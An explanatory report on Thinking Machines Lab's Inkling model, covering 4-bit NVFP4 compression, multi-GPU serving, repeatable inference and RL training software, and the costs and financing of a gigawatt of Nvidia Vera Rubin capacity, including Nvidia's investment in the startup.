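Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most weights are far smaller than 1, so every block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit number, called a scale, that multiplies each of them, as Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* explains.

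Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.30. With a scale of about 0.05, the format stores it as 6, because 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. A weight of 0.11 is 2.2 times the scale, which rounds to 2, so the model will use 0.10 instead. A weight of 0.01 rounds to zero. MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format, is coarser because its blocks have 32 weights and its scales must be powers of two, according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. Its scale for this block would be 1/16. The largest weight would be 4.8 times that scale, which rounds to 4, so the model would use 0.25 instead of 0.30.

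The scale adds 8 bits to every 16 weights, or half a bit each, so NVFP4 needs about 4.5 bits per weight. Inkling's weights, which take up 1.95 terabytes in 16-bit form, need only

975 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 550 gigabytes

Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling needs 2 terabytes of GPU memory in 16-bit form and 600 gigabytes in NVFP4. The NVFP4 files take up about 592 gigabytes, because only the routed experts are in NVFP4 and the other weights stay in 16 bits, according to vLLM, an open-source project whose software serves models. Each token uses 41 billion parameters, including six of the 256 routed experts in each layer, which implies that roughly 19 billion parameters are outside the routed experts. Those take up 37 gigabytes and the routed experts take up 538, for a total of 575. Extra 16-bit layers that help Inkling generate text faster probably account for most of the remaining 17 gigabytes.

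The smaller, 4-bit version runs on four of Nvidia's B300 GPUs instead of eight. It also computes faster on Blackwell GPUs, which can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Nvidia gives a peak 4-bit speed of 15 petaflops per Blackwell Ultra GPU, three times the 8-bit speed. The older Hopper GPUs have to convert the weights back to 16 bits first, so on them the 4-bit version saves only memory. For Inkling-Small, the memory requirement falls from 600 gigabytes to 180, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The model then fits on a single B300 and needs no links between GPUs.

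### The loss of accuracy

Nvidia reported that converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8-bit numbers to NVFP4 lowered its scores on key language tests by 1 percent or less. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's own models, gives more detail, comparing the 16-bit model with two NVFP4 versions, one made with Nvidia's default conversion and the other with scales chosen to minimize the rounding error in each block.

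| Test | 16-bit | NVFP4, default | NVFP4, chosen scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.9 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.9 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 53.0 | 55.5 | 56.8 |

Programming scores fell most, and better scales recovered nearly half of that loss. The long-document score rose, which rounding can hardly explain, so some of the other differences are probably due to chance too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that compressed versions of a later pair of models kept a median of about 99.5 percent of the original accuracy across 35 benchmarks.

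*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, like Inkling, has only its routed experts in NVFP4. Its developers compared the token probabilities of the compressed and original versions over 2.1 million tokens. The average divergence was about 0.03, which means the compressed model typically gave the original's tokens about 3 percent less probability.

Thinking Machines does not appear to have published such a comparison for Inkling. vLLM tested two ways of running the NVFP4 version, and both scored about 70 percent on a set of questions about images, below the company's published score of 73.5. Compression may explain the gap, but the test settings may also have differed. The two NVFP4 runs differed by 2.7 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so a gap of three points is weak evidence that compression lowered the score.

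Training in NVFP4 is harder than converting a finished model, because the rounding errors affect every update. One remedy is to round at random, so that a value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, and the errors average out. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way. To measure how NVFP4 affected the loss, its researchers copied the model at three points and continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4 percent higher on average, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). On much smaller models, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found a gap of 0.9 percent with Nvidia's recipe and 0.6 percent with a further correction. Thinking Machines has not disclosed which format it used to train Inkling.

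### Dividing a model among 72 GPUs

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a model. Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix into pieces, so that several GPUs work on the same layer and then add up their partial results. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. If each GPU in a 72-GPU rack held four of Inkling's routed experts per layer, the rack would have room for 288, enough for all 256 plus second copies of the 32 busiest.

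Spreading out the experts creates a lot of traffic. According to Raschka, Inkling represents a token as 6,144 numbers, and 64 of its 66 layers have experts. At two bytes per number, a token takes up 12.3 kilobytes. In each of those layers it has to travel to six experts, and six results have to come back:

12.3 kilobytes × 6 × 2 × 64 ≈ 9.4 megabytes per token

A 64,000-token prompt therefore generates about 600 gigabytes of traffic if all the experts are on other GPUs. If eight Rubin GPUs share the traffic equally, moving it takes at least 25 milliseconds over NVLink within a rack and at least 170 milliseconds over the network between racks. The arithmetic for the prompt, not counting attention, takes about 125 milliseconds if the GPUs reach 30 percent of their 8-bit peak. If the experts are in different racks, the GPUs could spend more time moving data than calculating.

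When the model writes an answer, its GPUs exchange very little data at a time, so the delay before each exchange matters more. vLLM's developers rewrote the step in which GPUs combine their partial results, cutting it from 40 microseconds to 8 for a single user. If this step occurs twice in each of Inkling's 66 layers, the change saves about 4 milliseconds per token. The whole model now takes about 7 milliseconds per token, so without the change it would take about 11.

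Such gains can make software less portable, even among Nvidia's own products. In *Running Thinking Machines Inkling model NVfp4*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user describes getting Inkling to run on eight DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop computers. The fast exchange code stopped with an error because it requires NVLink between the machines. Thinking Machines had included a setting to turn that code off, but the user also had to patch the attention kernel.

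### Serving Inkling

A model can process thousands of prompt tokens at once, so how quickly it processes a prompt depends mainly on how fast the GPUs do arithmetic, while how quickly it generates an answer depends mainly on memory speed. If the same GPUs do both, a long new prompt can delay answers already in progress. Some operators therefore use one group of GPUs for prompts and another for answers.

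The first group has to send the stored context to the second group. This context consists of the numbers that the attention layers have computed for earlier tokens. Inkling needs about 4 kilobytes per token for each of its 11 global layers, so a million-token conversation takes up about 45 gigabytes, plus a small amount for the local layers. If all 66 layers were global, the same conversation would take up 270 gigabytes. Storing the context also saves work because the server can reuse it at an agent's next step and process only the new tokens.

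Nvidia's *Inkling NVFP4*, a recipe for serving Inkling, compares two ways of using eight GB300 GPUs. In the combined setup, each group of four GPUs holds a full copy of the model and handles both prompts and answers. In the separate setup, one group processes prompts and the other generates answers. Nvidia replayed 3,541 requests from AI agents, with a median prompt of 64,000 tokens and a median answer of 400. About 90 percent of the prompt text was already in storage.

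The combined setup produced 192.4 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 144.0 for the separate one. Its median wait for the first token was 0.36 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds. Because so much of the text was in storage, reading took only about 5 percent of the GPU time, and half the GPUs were far too many for it. The separate setup could well be better for customers who send long documents only once.

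Both setups also draft several tokens ahead. Inkling has eight small extra layers that predict the next eight tokens, one after another. The main model then checks all eight in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the predicted tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own, so each pass yields up to nine tokens.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a rule for accepting the drafting layers' guesses without changing the probabilities of the model's answers. If the drafting layers gave a token an 80 percent probability and the main model gives it 60 percent, the software accepts it three times out of four. If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement in a way that makes up for the difference.

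In vLLM's tests on four GB200 GPUs, each user received 380 tokens per second with drafting and 140 without. Each round with drafting produced 4.5 tokens on average, but output was only 2.7 times as fast because drafting and checking lengthened the round from about 7 milliseconds to 12.

### Making outputs repeatable

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the software always picks the most probable token. Horace He explained the cause in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

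Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. He showed that this isn't the main cause, because a server that processes the same batch of requests twice gets identical results. But batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.

He and his colleagues wrote batch-invariant kernels, which always use the same order. For example, an ordinary attention kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 or two of 500, depending on how busy the GPU is. The new kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

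To test the kernels, they gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Without the new kernels, the model produced 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Repeatability made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the first repeatable version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than normal. Few chatbot users would accept that delay, but it can be worthwhile for researchers who need to know whether a change in a result is real. The developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, later built a repeatable mode on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards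 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

The kernels do not guarantee the same answers on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can also change a model's responses. A company that moves a model to another maker's chips should therefore retest it.

### Why training and serving software must agree

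In reinforcement learning, serving software usually generates the attempts and separate training software computes the updates. The standard method assumes that both give each token the same probability. If they use different kernels, the probabilities differ slightly even with identical weights, so the model is in effect trained on a different model's attempts. A difference of 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, would change the probability of a 4,000-token attempt by a factor of about 55.

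Engineers can correct for this by weighting what the model learns from each token. If the serving software gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the training software gives it 40 percent, the token counts 0.8 times as much. He tested the correction with an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. Without it, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it when the two programs produced exactly the same numbers. Exact agreement was useful but not essential in this one small experiment.

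Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs keep generating attempts while others update the weights. Many attempts therefore come from a slightly older version of the model, even if the training and serving software produce exactly the same results from the same weights.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert if two experts have nearly equal scores. The training program Miles avoids this by recording which experts the serving software chose and using the same ones in training. LMSYS trained all of Inkling's weights this way on 48 GB300 GPUs, and the divergence between the training and serving programs stayed around 0.001, about the same as in He's corrected run. The optimizer, which works out the weight updates, typically stores 12 bytes per parameter, or 11.7 terabytes for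 Inkling. The 48 GPUs have only 13.8 terabytes of memory for everything, so Miles moved some of the data to disk.

### Joint and separate work

The companies have documented very little joint work on this software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, in its X post announcing Inkling, said it trained the model on GB300 racks under the March partnership. But the company also said it had developed Inkling in less than nine months, which suggests it started in late 2025, before the partnership was public. Nvidia states in its model catalog that it neither owns nor developed Inkling.

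Nvidia created NVFP4 and published the GB300 serving recipe. Thinking Machines developed Inkling and did the repeatability research, which came out six months before the deal. The recipe labels Inkling's 4-bit weights with the name of Nvidia's conversion tool, Model Optimizer. Thinking Machines probably used the tool, but other developers do too, so using it isn't evidence of a special collaboration.

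Thinking Machines has been more specific about its work with other organizations. According to vLLM, it developed Inkling's attention kernel for Nvidia GPUs with Colfax Research. In its launch post, Thinking Machines credits RadixArk for SGLang and Miles, Inferact for vLLM, and three other partners for further software, but does not list Nvidia. Nvidia and Thinking Machines may well be working together privately on software for Vera Rubin, since Thinking Machines is due to start using those racks in early 2027.

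### Dependence on Nvidia

People who download Inkling do not have to run it on Nvidia hardware. Several open-source programs can run it, and because Thinking Machines also published the 16-bit weights, anyone can convert them to a format that suits other chips. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes a version 86 percent smaller than the original for llama.cpp, a program for running models on limited hardware. That version would still take up about 270 gigabytes and is noticeably less accurate.

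AMD's chips are the main alternative. SGLang could run the 16-bit version on AMD's MI35X chips at launch, using a general-purpose attention kernel instead of the one written for Nvidia. vLLM didn't support AMD at launch because Inkling's unusual way of representing token positions required a new kernel. By late November, vLLM supported three AMD chips through an MXFP4 version of the model, according to its *thinkingmachines/Inkling*. The newest, the MI355X, does 4-bit arithmetic directly, while the MI300X emulates it. vLLM gives speeds only for Nvidia's GB200, so it is unclear how much performance a customer would lose by switching to AMD.

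Thinking Machines itself is harder to move off Nvidia hardware. It needs software for training as well as serving, and it has published much less about its training system. But rewriting software costs little compared with the hardware. If a port took 50 engineers a year at $1 million each, it would cost $50 million, or half a percent of a $10 billion chip order. Thinking Machines' PMPP-Hard results suggest that AI models can do more and more of this work. The delay would probably hurt the company more than the engineers' pay, since a year is a long time for a company that released its first two generations of models within four months.

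AMD, like Nvidia, invested in Thinking Machines' seed round in 2025, so it has some reason to help the startup port its software to AMD chips. But the startup doesn't appear to have announced any large deployment of those chips. Its promise to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems probably ties it to Nvidia more tightly than its software does.

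## What a gigawatt costs and how a startup could pay for it

Thinking Machines Lab had raised a little more than $2 billion when it announced the Nvidia deal, according to The Next Web. A one-gigawatt data center full of Vera Rubin racks costs about $47 billion. Others will have to put up most of that money, and their terms will determine who loses if the startup can't pay.

### Estimates for one gigawatt

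Jensen Huang gave the best-known figure in August 2025 on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), where he said a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia supplies about $35 billion. EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026) reports that he again gave about $50 billion in Berlin on October 21, 2026, this time listing the site, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling.

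Outside estimates were once much lower. The research firm Bernstein put a gigawatt of GB200 racks at $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and suspected that Nvidia was thinking of later generations. In June 2026 it estimated $47.3 billion for Vera Rubin, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*

| Estimate | Chip generation | Total (billions) | Part for computers (billions) |
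|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, August 2025 | not stated | $50–60 | about $35 (Nvidia's share) |
| Bernstein, late 2025 | GB200 | $35 | about $20 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | $40.5 | – |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | $47.3 | $32.3 |
| Huang, October 2026 | not stated | about $50 | – |

Huang's figure was probably too high for the machines on sale in 2025, but it is about right for the ones Thinking Machines plans to use. In November 2025, he told analysts that the cost of Nvidia's products per gigawatt rises with each generation. It was $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell, and he expected more for Rubin, according to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*.

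The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's servers, has also estimated the cost of a Vera Rubin data center at $47 billion per gigawatt, as Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. But his number of racks, price per rack and electricity bill are identical to Bernstein's, so the two estimates almost certainly have the same origin and shouldn't be treated as independent.

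### Where the money goes

Bernstein priced a Rubin GPU at about $55,000 and a complete rack at $9.1 million. It assumed that the racks use 78 percent of the site's power, enough for 3,557 racks, or about 256,000 GPUs. Multiplying the cost of each part of a rack by 3,557 gives the following breakdown.

| Part | Per rack (millions) | Per gigawatt (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without their memory | $3.96 | $14.1 | 30% |
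| CPUs | $0.18 | $0.6 | 1% |
| Memory and storage | $3.2 | $11.4 | 24% |
| Networking | $1.27 | $4.5 | 10% |
| Cooling and power parts in the rack | $0.31 | $1.1 | 2% |
| Other parts | $0.2 | $0.6 | 1% |
| Land, buildings, and the site's power and cooling equipment | – | $15.0 | 32% |

SiliconANGLE wrote in March that GPUs make up about two thirds of the $50 billion. Huang gave roughly the same share for everything Nvidia sells, including CPUs and network switches. Bernstein estimates that the GPUs and their attached memory cost $18 billion, or 38 percent of the total.

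Memory is the least predictable cost because of this year's shortage. The fast memory attached to the GPUs cost about $16.60 per gigabyte when Bernstein made its estimate, but Bernstein expected the price to reach $53 by 2027, when Vera Rubin ships in large numbers. A rack has 20.7 terabytes of this memory, so the cost per rack would rise from about $340,000 to $1.1 million. That would add $2.7 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. Flash memory, which storage drives use, was already about eleven times as expensive in May 2026 as in April 2023.

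At older prices, the memory and storage in a rack would cost about $2 million instead of $3.2 million. The difference is $4.3 billion per gigawatt, about twice what Thinking Machines had raised by March. According to Bernstein, it also explains why many press estimates were lower, at around $8 million per rack. Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers. A fixed price agreed in March would have protected Thinking Machines from some of the increase, but nobody outside the two companies knows whether it has one.

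All these totals assume that the gigawatt is the power of the whole site. If it covers the racks alone, it could power about 4,550 of them at Bernstein's assumed 220 kilowatts each, and they would cost $41.4 billion. The larger site needed to hold them would add about $19.2 billion, for a total of $60.6 billion.

### The cost of one year

The yearly cost of computing depends on how long each part of the data center lasts, and the building lasts much longer than the racks inside it. Owners therefore write off each item over the years they expect to use it, usually four to six for servers. The table below does this for the racks, using Bernstein's figure of $32.3 billion, and spreads the $15 billion for the site over 15 years.

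A gigawatt running at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of US industrial prices that gives more weight to states with many data centers. At that price:

8.76 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.73 billion

| Yearly cost (billions) | Racks last 4 years | Racks last 5 years | Racks last 6 years |
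|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | $8.1 | $6.5 | $5.4 |
| Site | $1.0 | $1.0 | $1.0 |
| Electricity | $0.7 | $0.7 | $0.7 |
| Total | $9.8 | $8.2 | $7.1 |
| Racks' share of the total | 82% | 79% | 76% |

The racks cost far more than everything else combined. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein considers high, electricity would cost only $1.3 billion a year. Paying the higher price adds $0.6 billion a year, while using the racks for five years instead of four saves $1.6 billion.

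The table leaves out interest, maintenance and taxes. Epoch AI includes them in a model of a gigawatt of GB200 racks, an older and cheaper generation, and gets about $8.5 billion a year. Its total rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the price of the servers and 13 percent of the price of the facility each year to cover write-offs and the cost of capital. Applying those rates to Bernstein's prices for Vera Rubin gives $9.7 billion a year, or $10.4 billion with electricity.

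Huang has argued that an inferior chip could be too expensive even if it were free, because the site itself costs so much. In his March 2026 keynote, he put the cost of a gigawatt site at about $40 billion over 15 years "even when you put nothing on it", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). Bernstein's figure of $15 billion is much lower, and Huang's may include electricity and interest. Even $40 billion over 15 years is only $2.7 billion a year, compared with $6.5 billion a year for racks that last five years. On those numbers, free chips would cost more per unit of work than Nvidia's only if they did less than about 30 percent as much work.

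A busy data center might earn enough to cover these costs. 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026) reports that Huang, speaking in Berlin, gave the example of a data center with $40 billion in yearly revenue, which would lose $10 billion if it opened three months late. Thinking Machines earns far less. Press reports in September put its annualized revenue between just over $100 million and several hundred million, according to The Next Web. Even $500 million would pay for only about three weeks of a gigawatt.

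### Installing the machines in stages

In September Thinking Machines was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion. Together with the $2 billion it raised earlier, some of which it has already spent, that would be about a sixth of the cost of a gigawatt. But the company doesn't need the whole gigawatt at once. A first stage of 50 megawatts would have about 178 racks, which cost $1.6 billion, and the company could delay the next stage until it had more customers or investors.

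Other customers have also left their later purchases open. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia announced that Anthropic was "initially adopting 1 gigawatt" of its systems. If a startup stops after its first stage, the owner of the installed racks bears the loss on them. Nvidia loses the later orders, though it could sell those racks to someone else while racks are scarce.

Faster installation would also help, because racks bring in no revenue until they have cables and cooling. In October Nvidia introduced data center modules that arrive in shipping containers, already assembled and tested. The company says they can cut installation from six months to as little as 14 days if the site has power, cooling and a network ready. Deliveries are due to begin in early 2027, about when Thinking Machines wants its first racks.

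Building in stages spreads out the cost but does not lower it. A company that installs 50 megawatts a year would need 20 years to reach a gigawatt, and its first racks would be obsolete long before then.

### Renting, and the agreement with Google Cloud

On April 22, 2026, six weeks after the Nvidia announcement, Google Cloud (2026) announced a new agreement to supply more computing capacity to Thinking Machines, a customer since 2025. The startup would be one of the first to use Google's A4X Max machines, which contain GB300 NVL72 racks. In early tests, these machines trained and served the startup's models twice as fast as the previous generation of GPUs.

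Along with the racks, Google supplies a network that quickly moves updated weights from the GPUs that train a model to the ones that generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Other Google services assign jobs to machines, repair faults automatically and store data. Thinking Machines uses these services to train its own models and to run Tinker, and Nvidia has confirmed that Tinker is expanding on these machines.

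Google did not announce a price, a duration or a number of GPUs. SiliconANGLE relayed a TechCrunch source's estimate that the deal was worth "single-digit billions". The SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the price of a GB300 GPU on a six-year contract at about $4 an hour. If Google charges the same and the contract is worth $5 billion over five years, Thinking Machines would get roughly 28,500 GPUs. They would fill roughly 400 racks on a site of about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of a gigawatt.

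The agreement suggests that Thinking Machines is comfortable renting Nvidia's hardware through another company even though it deals with Nvidia directly. It also rents this way from Crusoe, under a contract worth $65 million a year. However, a startup that needed GPUs in April had little choice but to rent, since Vera Rubin was not yet available and building a data center takes years. So the agreement is weaker evidence about what the company will do in 2027.

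If Thinking Machines failed to pay, Google would still have the racks. It could probably find another tenant easily at the moment, but it would lose money if rental prices had fallen. Nvidia would already have its money for the racks, although its shares in the startup would lose much of their value.

AI labs also rent computing capacity on the scale of a gigawatt. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft Azure, while Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Microsoft bears most of the risk that Anthropic might not pay its bills.

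Owners of scarce GPUs can demand strict rental terms. Startups often want short contracts, because they expect to raise more money later and don't know how much computing they will need by then. Nishball and colleagues found that few of the newer cloud companies still offered one-year rentals, and that some of those wanted up to the full price in advance. A startup that prepays takes on risk that the cloud company would otherwise bear. At $4 per GPU per hour, renting 256,000 GPUs would cost about $9 billion a year, and Rubin GPUs will probably cost more.

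### Borrowing against chips and contracts

A company that wants to own the racks can borrow most of the price, using them as collateral. CoreWeave did this in August 2023, when it borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia H100 GPUs, as *The Fab visualizations* recounts. Lenders had no experience with such loans and treated the chips rather like aircraft or rail cars, which lose value fairly predictably.

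Lenders now care more about who will use the chips. In March 2026, CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan backed by a commitment from Meta. The fixed-rate part carries 5.9 percent interest, only slightly more than Meta pays on its own bonds, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 10 percent. The lenders were in effect lending to Meta and charging a little extra for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to carry out the project properly.

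Lenders typically finance 70 to 80 percent of the value of the GPUs. If they lent 75 percent of the $32.3 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks, Thinking Machines would need $8.1 billion of its own, nearly all the money it would have raised after the round it was discussing in September. But in mid-2026, according to Nishball and colleagues, lenders still wanted a long contract or a guarantee from a large company with a good credit rating. Thinking Machines is not such a company, so its own promise to use the machines would not persuade them.

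Some AI laboratories have borrowed anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* gives xAI's $20 billion debt package as an example. But xAI had the backing of Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world.

Suppose a startup buys $100 million of racks with $25 million of its own money and a $75 million loan. Two years later, it has repaid $25 million of the loan and goes bankrupt. If the racks then sell for $35 million, the lenders are $15 million short of the $50 million they are owed, and the shareholders have lost their whole $25 million. If a company like Meta had committed to paying for the computing, the lenders could still collect from that company.

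### Guarantees from Nvidia

In November 2025, an analyst asked Huang how much of the coming construction would need financing from suppliers. Huang replied that his customers' financing was "up to them", but by mid-2026 Nvidia was guaranteeing some of that financing.

In the program that Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia promises a cloud company a minimum price for its GPUs, typically for six years. If the cloud company can't find customers at a better price, Nvidia has to rent the GPUs itself. In return, Nvidia gets a share of any revenue above the minimum. In their example, the minimum is $3.68 per GPU-hour in the first year, and customers pay $6.75. Nvidia takes 40 percent of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the cloud company keeps $5.52. If the market price fell to $2, Nvidia would have to pay $3.68 for computing worth $2.

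Lenders accept this promise because Nvidia has an excellent credit rating. They check that the cloud company could make its loan payments even with Nvidia as its only customer, and usually want its cash flow to be at least 1.3 times those payments. SemiAnalysis sells advice to such lenders, so its enthusiasm for the program deserves some caution.

A startup like Thinking Machines could benefit from an Nvidia guarantee without signing anything with Nvidia. A cloud company could buy Vera Rubin racks with a loan backed by the guarantee and rent them to the startup for a year or two at a time. If the startup left and no other customer replaced it, Nvidia would have to cover the cloud company's shortfall at about the same time as Nvidia's shares in the startup fell in value.

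Nvidia has also backed OpenAI's own lease on a data center in Ohio. A few weeks before the companies announced the deal, Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, put the guarantee at $250 billion and likened it to cosigning a lease. Nvidia has to step in if OpenAI stops paying the rent. Investors noticed the risk, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 percent on the morning after the first reports, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

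In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for computing. Kessler (2026) reported that Nvidia would guarantee up to 25 percent of the deals, or as much as $125 billion. The outside lenders would bear any losses beyond the guarantee.

### Selling more shares

A startup can also raise money by selling new shares, and it never has to repay that money. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion this way in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If OpenAI fails, every lender and landlord has a claim on its remaining assets before those investors do.

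OpenAI gave up less than 1 percent of the company for its $11 billion. If Thinking Machines raised $47 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, the new investors would own 54 percent of it. Selling shares is therefore a poor way to buy a gigawatt outright but a good way to rent a small part of one. At $4 per GPU-hour, $6 billion would rent the full gigawatt for about eight months, or a 50-megawatt first stage for more than 13 years.

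### The likeliest route

The public evidence suggests that Thinking Machines will rent the computing capacity in stages and pay for it by selling new shares. Both of the large computing contracts it has announced since March are rentals. It has not announced a loan, a site or a purchase of land, and a company of about 120 people would have trouble running a large data center as well as training models. The main evidence for a purchase is SiliconANGLE's report that Thinking Machines "will purchase" the hardware, which goes further than the companies' own announcement. Nvidia might still be providing undisclosed help by guaranteeing the debts of whichever company owns the racks.

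Thinking Machines is private and doesn't publish accounts, so firmer evidence would probably have to come from the companies it deals with. If it rents from a listed cloud company, that company might name it in a press release or in the section of its securities filings on large contracts. If it buys racks with borrowed money, the lender would normally file a public notice of its claim on the equipment. Nvidia's quarterly reports disclose its guarantees, but often don't name the customer.

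## Nvidia's stake in Thinking Machines Lab

Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and again in March 2026, and in September 2026 it was reportedly in talks to invest a third time. Neither company has disclosed how much Nvidia paid or how much of the startup it owns, but the prices other investors paid or discussed allow a rough estimate.

### The seed round and the failed talks

In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Thinking Machines had raised close to $2 billion in its seed round, or first large funding, at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. When the company confirmed the round in July, it gave a valuation of $12 billion, which is the $10 billion plus the new money. The company had no product or revenue yet, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued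 at $12b*.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow, Accel and Jane Street took part. Sacra also lists the government of Albania, where Murati was born. Together the investors paid $2 billion for a sixth of the company, or about 0.83 percent per $100 million. With so many investors, Nvidia probably put in no more than a few hundred million dollars, enough for 2 or 3 percent at most.

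By November 2025, Thinking Machines was in early talks to raise more money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and some people with knowledge of the talks expected $55 billion or $60 billion, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025). That would have more than quadrupled its valuation in four months, when Tinker had been on sale for only a month. In January, Barret Zoph and two colleagues left for OpenAI, and The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* warned that the round could be in jeopardy. The round never closed, which The Next Web partly attributes to the departures, but the price alone could have put investors off.

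### The March investment

Thinking Machines Lab was hard to price when Nvidia invested in March 2026. Its seed valuation was eight months old, and investors had just declined to invest at four times that valuation. SiliconANGLE noted that it was unclear whether Nvidia's money had raised the valuation.

Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab may not have agreed on a share price in March. Investors who can't settle on a valuation sometimes buy a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at the next round's price, often with a discount. With a 20 percent discount, a $500 million note would turn into $625 million worth of shares. There is no public evidence that Nvidia did this, but it would explain why nobody has reported a valuation for March.

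### The round reported in September

On September 3, 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel was in talks to lead the round. According to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, in this first version of the story Nvidia had only discussed taking part.

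The Information then raised the figure from "at least $1 billion" to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. Most other outlets kept the first number, and one published a full analysis of it the day after the update. The first number was still technically correct, but it suggested that the company could afford much less. The racks for a first stage of 50 megawatts cost about $1.6 billion, so $1 billion wouldn't cover them, but $6 billion would buy nearly four times as many.

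Amir Efrati, one of the reporters on the story, said on X that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. Venture capital firms regularly tell their investors how their holdings are doing. As the lead investor in the seed round, Andreessen Horowitz was well placed to know the terms, and misleading its investors could get it into legal trouble. But it also had a reason to sound optimistic, since a $40 billion price would more than triple the value of its seed shares. The report is therefore good evidence that talks took place at about this price, but weak evidence that they would succeed.

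PYMNTS called the new price a fourfold increase because it compared $40 billion with the 2025 pre-money valuation of $10 billion. A seed investor's gain would be smaller, because 1 percent of the company cost $120 million in that round and would now be worth $400 million, or 3.3 times as much, if the company had issued no shares since.

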